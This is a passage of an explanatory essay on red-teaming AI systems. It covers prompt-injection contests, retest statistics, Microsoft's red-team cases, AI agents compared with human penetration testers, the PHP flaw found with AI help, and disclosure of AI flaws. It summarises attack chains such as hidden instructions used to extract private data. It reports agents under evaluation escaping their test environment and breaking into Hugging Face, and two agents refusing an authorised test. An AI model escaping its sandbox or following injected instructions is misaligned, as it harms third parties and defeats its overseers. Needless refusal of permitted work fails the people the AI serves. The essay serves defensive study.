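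Filters can add another layer. In the email contest, text classifiers caught between 60% and 68% of attacks, while a second language model used as a judge caught 99.4% and forced attackers to make five or six times as many attempts. Combining defences substantially reduced successful attacks. The freight company can do all this itself, but if the library's default settings made the mistake likely, its maintainer in Nairobi also needs to know.

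Finally, the team retests. It repeats the original attack, tries variations on it, and checks that the assistant can still do its job, since a repair that stops sales staff from finding their own customers' shipments will soon be undone. The organisers of the email contest did something similar after the first phase, when they strengthened the defences, blocked reworded copies of earlier attacks, and invited people to try again. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, warn that red-teaming becomes a performance if an organisation doesn't track the problems found and verify the repairs.

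### How much a hundred tries can show

If the team sends the original message 100 more times after the repair and it never works, they can judge how much that proves with the same calculation as for Matt Blaze's random blocks on the Clipper chip. When each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The manager who called the failure minor was thinking of a single email. A scammer who sent one email to each of the 400 employees would almost certainly succeed with at least one.

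The table also gives the result for the lowest and highest rates that Dziemian and colleagues recorded for any model in their competition.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same reasoning limits what a clean retest can prove. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in 100 tries is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

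(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If an attack fails a hundred times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Testers often estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of consecutive failed attempts.

This is a problem for the freight company, because the attack worked only about 2% of the time before the repair. If the repair had done nothing, the team would have had a 13% chance of seeing 100 failed attacks in a row. To get that chance below 5%, it would have needed 149 failed attacks in a row. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, and even at 0.1%, a scammer who wrote to all 400 employees once would have about a one-in-three chance of getting through. The changed permissions are more reassuring than the retest, because the team can check directly that the database does not return other customers'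 records.

Tries may not be independent. Suppose the attack always works on 2% of mailboxes, perhaps those with very long message histories, and never on the rest. Sending it 100 times to one randomly chosen mailbox would then have a 2% chance of succeeding, not the 87% expected if each try independently had a 2% chance. A team that tested only one unaffected mailbox would never see the attack succeed. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later tries more likely to work. An engineer should therefore vary the mailboxes and messages and report how she did it, because "no successes in 100 tries" could describe very different tests.

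### The model and the system around it

Testing a model means examining its responses to text, images or other input. Testing a system also covers the search, filters, databases, permissions and people around the model. The freight company's supplier may have tested its model for months. Such testing benefits every customer, but the supplier couldn't have found the administrator's account, because that existed only at the freight company.

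Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products, including both models and applications built on them, in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work, several of which concern the difference between models and applications. They found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, partly because the model is usually one of many components and an attacker can combine weaknesses in several of them. In one operation, the team got an application to reveal the names of its internal functions, used a hidden instruction to make it write a program that called them, and ran the program to extract private data.

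In another case, the team found a flaw unrelated to AI in a service that used AI to process videos. The service ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source package for handling audio and video, and a malicious video file could have given an attacker access to the service's internal resources. The developers updated the package and isolated it from the network. Security engineers routinely check for outdated components, which a tester might never discover by conversing with the model.

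Models have weaknesses of their own. When the team tested a model that could read images, the model usually refused written requests for help with illegal activity but was much easier to mislead through a picture. Any application that used the model and accepted pictures could inherit the problem. But the consequences depend on the application, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same model poses a far greater risk when summarising patient records than when helping someone write fiction.

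The company is describing its own work, and it doesn't report how many flaws the team missed or how many of the team's findings the product teams fixed. The individual cases are still convincing because they show a mechanism that anyone who has run such software will recognise.

Majumdar and colleagues go much further. They say that current practice concentrates on finding faults in models already built, whereas red-teaming began in the military as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it. They propose "micro-level" red-teaming of the model alongside "macro-level" red-teaming of the whole system, through seven stages from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the freight company's testers would have asked whether employees needed an AI assistant or just a better search box. At the last stage, they would check whether copies of everyone's email remained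 on a server after the company switched the assistant off.

These are good questions, but the paper doesn't test its framework, so it can't show that seven stages of red-teaming find more problems than a single thorough test of the system. The proposal also broadens a term that was already loosely defined. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the field and found no agreement on what AI red-teaming covered or how it related to the older practice in cybersecurity. They warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". If a company hires a red team of four people for three weeks, someone else should question the business plan.

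### A branch of security testing or a separate trade

People who test AI models and people who test computer systems have mostly worked apart. Sinha and colleagues compared what each group reports, using an existing review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the preparation, scanning and vulnerability analysis that security testers normally do first.

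They conclude that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of security red-teaming. They argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether that is through a model or a forgotten password. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, while careful design can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Security testers also have decades of experience with written rules, shared tools and ways of reporting flaws. Adapting these should be quicker and cheaper than inventing replacements, as it was when companies moved their systems onto the internet and later into the cloud.

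Those who disagree think AI is fundamentally different from other software. Sinha and colleagues report that supporters of this view want separate reporting centres and bug bounties for AI, and fear that adopting cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Programmers can often fix an ordinary flaw with a small change to the code, while many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues answer that security engineers have dealt with unfixable flaws before. Some flaws in modern processors, and in the system that directs traffic between internet networks, have lasted for years, and engineers manage them with layers of protection.

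That answer is persuasive for the email assistant, where most of the damage depended on an excessive permission. It is weaker for harms without an attacker. If a chatbot gives bad advice to someone who is grieving, there may be no single fault to report. Sinha and colleagues partly accept this and advise security teams to consult psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists when the risk calls for it. Majumdar and colleagues also favour borrowing from cybersecurity, but concede that its methods may not transfer well to systems that behave unpredictably and affect people in complicated ways.

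The two groups are probably closer than the count of papers suggests, because companies don't publish most of their testing. Microsoft's team, which grew out of the company's earlier security work, looks for both kinds of weakness. The dispute also matters less for hiring than it seems, because both sides would want the freight company's team to include someone who understands permissions and someone who understands language models. They would differ mainly over who should write the procedures.

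### From DEF CON to the competitions of 2026

In August 2023, DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted a public red-teaming event for large language models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models and produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics (OODA Loop, *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*). They tested models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*).

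The contest's organisers used a quiz-style points board. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that participants could earn 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. The format made the contest easy to join, but it rewarded participants for producing a failure just once, however rare that failure was.

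The organisers of the 2024 event set a harder task. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a second model that filtered harmful requests and answers. Participants had to find "flaws", meaning behaviour that departed from the purpose and abilities described in the model's published documentation. They submitted 200 reports, and a panel that included the model's developers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

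The documentation stated, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single offensive answer was consistent with that claim. To refute it, a participant had to show that the model answered clearly more than 5% of such questions. If the model answered 3 out of 20, its failure rate would appear to be 15%, but a model that refused exactly 95% would do that badly about 8% of the time by chance. If it answered 15 out of 100, that would be strong evidence against the claim, since chance would produce such a result less than once in a thousand tests.

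Many participants found this frustrating at first. McGregor and colleagues describe one of them, a security engineer who began by submitting single examples of harmful answers, as he might have reported a security hole in a website. The panel rejected them because one example didn't show a general failure. It then introduced payments of $50 for interesting single cases and $500 for systematic ones. It received so many bypasses of the safety filter that it stopped paying $50 for those. The engineer learned to build a statistical case and eventually earned $2,350, including a prize for the best body of work.

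The reports also led the organisers to discover that they had connected the filter more permissively than they had intended. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. The filter and the model might have looked sound in separate tests, but the connection between them made the safeguards easier to bypass.

Since then, competitions have mostly focused on AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email or changing files. The competitions have grown much larger, but their results aren't directly comparable because each organiser counted attempts and successes differently.

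| Exercise | Date | Participants | Volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | August 2023 | 2,244 | Over 17,000 conversations | Points for single failures |
| DEF CON 2024 | August 2024 | 495 | 200 reports | $7,400 in bounties |
| Email assistant contest | December 2024 to April 2025 | 839 | 461,640 attempts | About 3,000 different messages triggered the tool and evaded defences |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes |
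| HackerOne and Hack The Box contest | September 2025 | 217 active | 11 tasks | About 98% solved the first task and 34% the last |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Published March 2026 | 464 | About 272,000 attempts | 8,648 successes |

The largest of these covered 22 models in 44 simulated settings, including shopping and health care. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks hidden in outside material, such as a web page or document, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, against 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation. The freight company's assistant is exposed to hidden attacks because it reads outside material all day. The organisers also replayed a selection of the best attacks. A single try made the models break between 20% and 60% of the rules tested, depending on the model, and with ten tries most models broke nearly all of them.

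*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day hacking contest in which success fell steeply when defences had several steps. Nearly all participants could get past a simple safeguard, but only about a third solved the final task. People who enter a hacking contest are presumably more skilled than average, so this is reasonable evidence that layered defences slow attackers down.

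The lowest and highest rates in the probability table come from the newest competition, in which all 13 models failed at least sometimes. Attackers had the lowest success rate against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and the highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Both companies have released newer models since, so the ranking is out of date and less instructive than the pattern over time. For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts, and the attackers didn't run out of ideas during the competition.

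Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the assistant's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A stranger writing to the freight company would have to guess both. But a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A single participant produced a family of closely related attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An average over hundreds of people may therefore understate what one very good attacker can do, and a company that hires three competent testers can't assume that any of them is that good.

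Competitions also cover only part of the work in the freight company's test. The organisers choose the target, build the system and define success in advance, so participants practise attacking but seldom have to decide what matters or fix anything. Doing well in them shows real skill, but the person who found the administrator's account by reading a settings file would not have won a prize for it.

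### What engineers miss

A policy researcher at a Georgetown University research centre won the grand prize for the best single report at DEF CON 2024. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how the winner started like everyone else, by trying to get past the safety filter. The researcher then read the documentation closely and noticed that it didn't say whether the model was suitable for giving legal advice. When the researcher asked about laws that did not exist, the model described them confidently. After the panel asked for more evidence, the researcher submitted 20 different prompts with statistics, and the developers changed the documentation to warn users against relying on the model for professional advice.

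The security engineer and the policy researcher looked at the same system. The engineer found ways around the filter, and the researcher found an ordinary use in which the model would mislead an honest person. Two people are too few to attribute this difference to their professions, and McGregor and colleagues mention that the policy researcher also had experience testing neural networks. Their stories are better evidence that a second point of view can help than that policy researchers make better testers.

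Lawyers would have helped judge the answers as well as think of the questions. The winner concluded that anyone testing a model's legal advice needs a panel of lawyers. An engineer can count how often the freight company's assistant misquotes a contract, but may not recognise the misquotation that changes who pays when a ship arrives late.

Engineers may also misjudge harmful answers on subjects they don't know. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), researchers paid members of the public to attack a model. Some of the attacks required expert knowledge to evaluate, and the researchers weren't sure that their reviewers had it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people rating the same dangerous content sometimes gave scores 100 points apart when only the wording changed. The raters seem to have reacted to how alarming the text sounded. An engineer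 without medical training could likewise fail to see the danger in a wrong answer about drug doses if it was calm and well written.

Clinicians know what a dangerous answer looks like in their field and what a vulnerable person might ask. Microsoft's team has tested how chatbots respond to users in distress, including people who have lost a relative and people who talk about self-harm. It worked with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidance for those tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that using another model to score the answers works for simple tasks but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. They also think that an ordinary user stumbling on harmful content is probably worse than someone working hard to extract it. Security training teaches people to imagine deliberate attackers, which may lead them to overlook ordinary users.

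Red teams also need linguists and native speakers. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, but its team doesn't assume the same for languages with less written material online. At DEF CON, the panel began to require submissions in English because its members struggled to grade Japanese and Korean. That was practical for a two-day event, but it meant nobody could win a bounty for a failure that occurred only in another language. The Nairobi maintainer might notice that an assistant misreads a complaint written in Sheng, the city's mixture of Swahili and English, which a tester in Las Vegas would be unlikely to try.

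People whom a system may harm can contribute something that professional qualifications don't supply. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups tried to make language models behave harmfully. They made 82 attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes, and 52 succeeded. Their messages averaged 17 words, so they didn't need elaborate technical tricks. But organisers who recruit people because a harm affects them personally are also asking them to provoke that harm, and these participants found the work hard. Effort received the highest score on a standard workload questionnaire, and one participant asked to stop early.

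At the freight company, an affected user might be a dispatcher whose emails the assistant reads. Suppose her manager asks the assistant who has been complaining about the new shifts. The manager has permission to search the department's mail, so the request passes every check on the engineer's map, and the assistant produces an accurate list. A security tester could easily record this as correct behaviour, but the dispatcher would immediately see the harm in telling a manager which employees have complained.

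In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the public should have a say much earlier in the development of AI systems. They conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that organisers invited the public to evaluate systems that companies had already built, so participants had no direct influence over systems still in development. They ask whether such events protect the public or merely use it as a resource. For example, a dispatcher who joined the freight company's test in its third week could report the problem with the manager's question, but she couldn't easily persuade the company to leave staff email out of the assistant.

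Organisers have begun to mix professions deliberately. In November 2024, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston brought together 42 people with experience in fields such as medical informatics, generative AI and security to test whether a model would reproduce copyrighted material. *Red Teaming for Generative AI, Report on a Copyright-Focused Exercise* (2025) says that the organisers formed four teams of about ten, each mixed by education, career stage and expertise. The exercise can't show whether the mixing helped, because there was no unmixed team for comparison.

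None of these studies gave specialists and lay testers the same system, time and instructions and then compared what they found. The 2022 research comes closest. Its researchers tested their own models and found successful kinds of attack that their paid members of the public had missed. This favours specialists, but the researchers' testing was informal. It is also unclear who should count as a specialist. More than half of the 15 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), all of whom worked in or close to AI red-teaming, had been doing so for less than a year.

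A proper comparison would be fairly cheap to run. An organiser could give identical copies of the freight company's assistant to teams of engineers, teams of employees and mixed teams, each for the same number of hours. Reviewers who didn't know which team had written which report could then count the distinct problems, judge how serious they were, and check how many they could reproduce. The engineers' reports would probably be the easiest to reproduce, but the dispatchers might well find problems the engineers hadn't thought to look for.

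## Whether AI systems can replace human testers

The freight company could also have AI agents test its email assistant instead of hiring a red team. AI has become very good at finding flaws. In August 2026, researchers using AI models showed how to take over servers running PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. PHP's developers had noticed the underlying weakness two years earlier but had not fixed it. But a tester also has to confirm that a flaw is real, judge how serious it is, get it fixed, decide what to test and answer for the result. AI is taking over these tasks at different speeds.

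### Twelve days to find a flaw, ten weeks to repair it

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that about 70% of websites and web servers use PHP. The security firm Quarkslab audited PHP's code in 2024. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab reported, a PHP developer noticed another. If a web request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

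Nobody found a way to attack a server through this weakness at the time, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

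In July 2026 another security firm, Calif, began a new audit under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaw, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. This time there was a working attack, which let a stranger run code on a server without a password. The PHP Foundation gives most of the dates below. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports the attempted attack.

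| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw |
| 24 August and 18 September | The security firm Wiz, then OpenAI, report further ways to attack |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | Details start to circulate online |
| 21 October | The PHP project releases repairs for this flaw and a related one |

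Calif needed 12 days to find and report a working attack. Everything that followed, up to the release, took 71.

### Finding flaws

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to defeat language models in 30 online challenges. People who used a script to send some or all of their attempts solved a challenge 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for people who typed everything by hand. The study doesn't compare people with machines, because a person chose the challenge and the approach in both groups.

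Scripted sessions averaged 473 attempts and manual sessions averaged eight, so scripts should succeed more often even if each attempt is worse. People who can write such scripts may also be better testers to begin with. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but people who mixed the two methods solved fewer challenges (63.1%) than those who only used scripts (76.9%). This may be because people mixed methods mainly when they were struggling with a challenge. The data end in March 2025 and are better evidence that persistence helps than that AI systems can replace human testers.

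Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, did set people against machines. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with up to ten hours of active work. They gave the same network to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS, an agent system of their own that they ran in two versions. Each finding earned points for technical complexity (TC) and between 1 and 8 points for severity (W), and a tester's score was the sum over all n findings:

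S = (TC₁ + W₁) + (TC₂ + W₂) + … + (TCₙ + Wₙ)

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Complexity points | Severity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 100% | 21.8 | 64 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
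| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 12.4 | 13 | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The scoring rewarded difficult attacks more than an ordinary penetration test would, but this version would still have come second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings. The existing agents did much worse, and three of them found nothing because two refused the task and one stalled.

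The ten human testers together found 49 different weaknesses, most of them noticed by only one or two testers. ARTEMIS, with nine valid findings, matched a good individual but not a varied group. The test was also shorter than a normal engagement, and the university's IT staff allowed actions they would usually have blocked. The models' developers have since replaced all of them with stronger ones, so the scores are a minimum for what agents can do now.

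The PHP case is more recent, and more impressive because the flaw was in code that professionals had audited. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaw before attackers did. That seems right for the working attack, which Calif reported two months before the attempt that Amazon recorded. But a person had spotted the underlying problem in 2024. The PHP project had also scanned its code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, and the PHP Foundation doesn't credit that scan with the discovery. The result probably depended on who directed the model and for how long, as well as on which model they used.

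### Confirming that a flaw is real

Eight of the ten professionals in the university test submitted only valid findings. The better version of ARTEMIS was wrong about 18% of the time, and the other version 45%. ARTEMIS once reported logging in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately. Lin and colleagues expected agents that can operate a browser to overcome many such problems.

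A false vulnerability report can look as convincing as a real one until someone checks it, and for open-source software the maintainers have to do the checking. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a team of volunteers and paid developers. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs, the public identifiers for confirmed flaws, and closed 106 reports because they described no vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or didn't reproduce. It rejected about one report a day, or seven for every flaw it published, and still has a backlog. Ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw. Daubois doesn't say how many of the 106 reports came from AI tools, but he says the tools have made reports much easier to write and that PHP gets far more of them than it used to.

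The PHP team uses AI to keep up with security reports. OpenAI's Daybreak Red, which is restricted to approved defenders, traces a reported attack through PHP's code and checks whether it could do the damage claimed. It also groups reports that share a cause. A person still tries to reproduce each problem before the team replies with an analysis.

The maintainer in Nairobi has no paid colleagues, and apparently no one has offered her access to a restricted model. If she gets one report a week and spends three hours on each, then at PHP's ratio of about one real flaw in eight reports, she would spend about 24 unpaid hours over eight weeks for each real flaw. PHP also issues its own CVE identifiers, while a small project that relies on GitHub for them may wait weeks.

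False alarms continued during the October emergency, when people posted screenshots of successful attacks on social media. Volker Dusch, who handled communication for the PHP team, checked some of them. He told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that several of the attacks worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

### Judging how serious it is

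PHP's developers underrated the flaw in 2024 because they had no working attack and other problems had clear consequences. Once Calif demonstrated an attack, the repair became the security staff's top priority that day. AI supplied evidence that improved the judgement, but people still made it. Daubois says people who report flaws most often gloss over what an attacker controls, in what kind of application, and what the attacker gains. A model can help answer these questions for PHP in general, but somebody has to tell it how a break-in would harm a particular clinic.

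Website operators had to make their own judgement in October. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that hundreds of sites went offline on the day of the release. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. Attackers had exploited the flaw by late October, but mass attacks had not followed, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

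Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction. The small number of attacks doesn't answer this, because successful precautions and an exaggerated threat would both produce it. Staff at a clinic that closed its booking page for a day know how many appointments they lost, but they will never know whether anyone would have attacked the page. Better models might estimate that risk more accurately, but staff would still have to decide how many lost appointments to accept to avoid it.

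### Repairing software and getting the repair installed

AI models can write fixes, and they helped defenders test the ones for PHP. But in 2024 the PHP team already had several possible fixes and couldn't choose between them, so more proposals from a model might have made things worse. The choice depended on how much disruption PHP's users would tolerate, and the team feared the consequences of getting it wrong. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving from consensus to majority decisions.

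Three developers then worked on PHP's code day and night, because the same mistake could occur in many places and missing one would have meant another emergency release. They could set aside their other work because the foundation pays them full-time.

The PHP project publishes only source code, and most websites get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which package it for their own users. The PHP team therefore had to prepare these distributors before the release. It also helped coordinate patches for old versions it no longer supports, and worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare on rules to block attacks on unpatched sites. One distributor published the patched version more than six hours early, so attackers could study it before the others released theirs. An agent could have sent all the messages, but neither it nor the people involved could make competing companies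 keep the patch secret.

Installing the repair was even harder. Greig reports an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive official updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get the repair. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. Agents could do much of this for a company that keeps a good list of its systems. But many of the remaining servers probably belong to people who have forgotten about them and so won't give an agent permission to repair them.

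### Deciding what to test

ARTEMIS missed some weaknesses that people found. To see why, Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four of them, ranging from the name of the machine to a fairly full description. With hints, it found each one at least once. It could carry out the attacks but often didn't identify where to look. It also tended to report a minor problem and move on, whereas the best professionals investigated further.

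This weakness may be temporary, since newer models plan better and a company with enough computing power may not need to choose which of 8,000 machines to examine first. Choosing which harms to look for is a different problem because, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out, AI red-teaming has no standard definition of success, so an automated tester has no agreed target.

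An agent instructed to find unauthorised access at the freight company would miss the harm in the manager's question about who had been complaining. If the company asked a current model to list ways the assistant could harm staff, the list might well include that one, along with fifty others. Someone would then have to decide which ones the company cared about enough to fix. Managers and dispatchers might disagree, more about the workplace than about the software.

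### Answering for the result

Security staff who use AI report spending more time checking it. ISC2 (2026), a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 of them in May 2026. Over the previous year, 63% said they had spent more time reviewing AI output, and 65% said they had spent more time deciding when to trust it. Nearly nine in ten said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisation.

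Half said their organisation ultimately held human decision-makers accountable when this happened. Another 21% said it depended on how serious the problem was, 10% said accountability was ambiguous, and 8% said nobody was clearly responsible for the problem. So a person often takes the blame for a machine's advice, which is fair only if that person had the time and information to reject it.

AI agents can also cause harm while they are being tested or doing the testing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their cybersecurity skills left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security alarms went off, and its forensics staff later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two people from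 METR, an evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand the agents' behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, each of which could take weeks or months.

A human tester who broke into another company's systems might lose their job or face prosecution. An agent can't be punished in any way that would matter to its victims, so the organisation that runs it has to take responsibility for what it does, which makes supervision part of the cost of using one. In the university test, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, and a member of the IT department monitored the network. The better version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional,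 but the $59 covered only the fees for using the models. The widely quoted figure of $18 an hour is for the version that came seventh.

### Whether expertise is losing its value or moving elsewhere

People who think human expertise is losing its value can point out that finding flaws was the scarce skill, the one bug bounties reward, and that AI now does much of it cheaply. In the ISC2 survey, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff. The PHP team requires people to make every decision, but that rule doesn't prove that people decide better than models would. Models already check reports for the team, and people may be doing much of their work in 2026 only because nobody has automated it yet.

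Others think expertise is moving towards judgement and accountability. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) favours combining automation with human oversight. In the ISC2 survey, 62% did not think AI had reduced the need for basic security skills and 53% said it was creating entry-level jobs, so some must hold both views. However, ISC2 sells certificates in basic security skills. The example of PHP is more persuasive. As AI tools produced more reports, its foundation set up a security team in May 2026 and added a developer in July and another in September. AI made discovery easier and so increased the demand for people who could deal with the findings, at least in a project with sponsors to pay them.

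Present evidence suggests that expertise is shifting for people who understand a system well enough to repair it, and losing value for those who mostly run standard checks on other people's networks. To find out how long the first group's advantage will last, researchers could give the same few hundred flaw reports to models alone, to experienced engineers alone, and to engineers who see a model's verdict and may overrule it. They would then compare the verdicts with the findings of a later, careful investigation. If the engineers' changes made the verdicts more accurate, their judgement would be worth paying for. Otherwise, their main role would be to take the blame for mistakes.

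Pay and hiring data would show whether employers think AI can replace human testers, but only if researchers separate junior from senior staff and follow both for several years. Senior testers developed their judgement partly by doing the routine work that agents now do. If employers stop hiring juniors, senior pay could rise for a while just because nobody is being trained to replace the seniors.

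## Reporting flaws and protecting the people who find them

The Nairobi maintainer's library helps a language model write database queries by showing it each table's layout and a few sample rows, with an instruction never to repeat the rows to a customer. She tests a new version with a commercial model and a database of invented customers. When she asks about a parcel, the model's answer includes somebody else's address. She asks the same question in 200 new conversations, and the model reveals a sample row in six.

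It isn't obvious whose flaw this is. The model didn't follow an instruction, but the library shouldn't have sent it other people's addresses. She can fix her part that night by removing the sample rows, though this will make the queries somewhat worse. Only the company that makes the model can change it, and other libraries probably send sample rows too.

### How disclosure works for ordinary software

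Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer, including the affected version and the steps to reproduce the problem. The developer confirms the flaw, prepares a fix and obtains a CVE identifier. On an agreed date, the developer releases the fix and the finder may publish the details.

The deadline stops a company from ignoring a report for years, and the private period keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally gives them 45. If a flaw affects several products, the centre can contact all their developers and try to hold them to one date. This doesn't always work. In October 2026, a distributor published a fix from PHP's developers hours early.

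The procedure assumes that a given version of the software either has the flaw or doesn't, but the flaw the maintainer found appears only some of the time. If an analyst at the AI company tries her question once, there is a 97% chance that the model will answer correctly and the analyst will close the report. Even 20 tries would miss the leak more than half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%). The maintainer therefore has to report how often the leak occurs and how she measured that rate, as the organisers of the 2024 DEF CON contest required of their participants.

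She also struggles to work out whom to warn. In 200 conversations with each of two competitors' models, one leaks once and the other never does. By the rule of three, the second model's true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so she can't tell its maker that the model is safe. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations that receive AI flaw reports don't share them with others by default, so the finder has to notify every affected company. Majumdar and colleagues propose disclosure centres that would pass reports on automatically. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with the name of a Llama model.

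Even after a repair, there is no clear day when the flaw is gone and publication becomes safe. The company can retrain the model, add a filter or strengthen its built-in instructions, but a reworded question or the next version may bring the leak back. Suppose the company announces a repair and the maintainer sees no leaks in another 200 conversations. The leak rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 150 leaks a day if users asked 10,000 such questions daily.

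Removing the sample rows from the library is a more reliable repair, but it also reveals the flaw. GitHub lets maintainers prepare a security fix in private, but her code is public, so anyone who reads the released version may wonder why the rows are gone. An attacker could then try similar questions on products built with rival libraries. She should probably warn the maintainers of those libraries before releasing the fix, though that means more emails and a greater chance of a leak.

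### Where to send the report, and what to put in it

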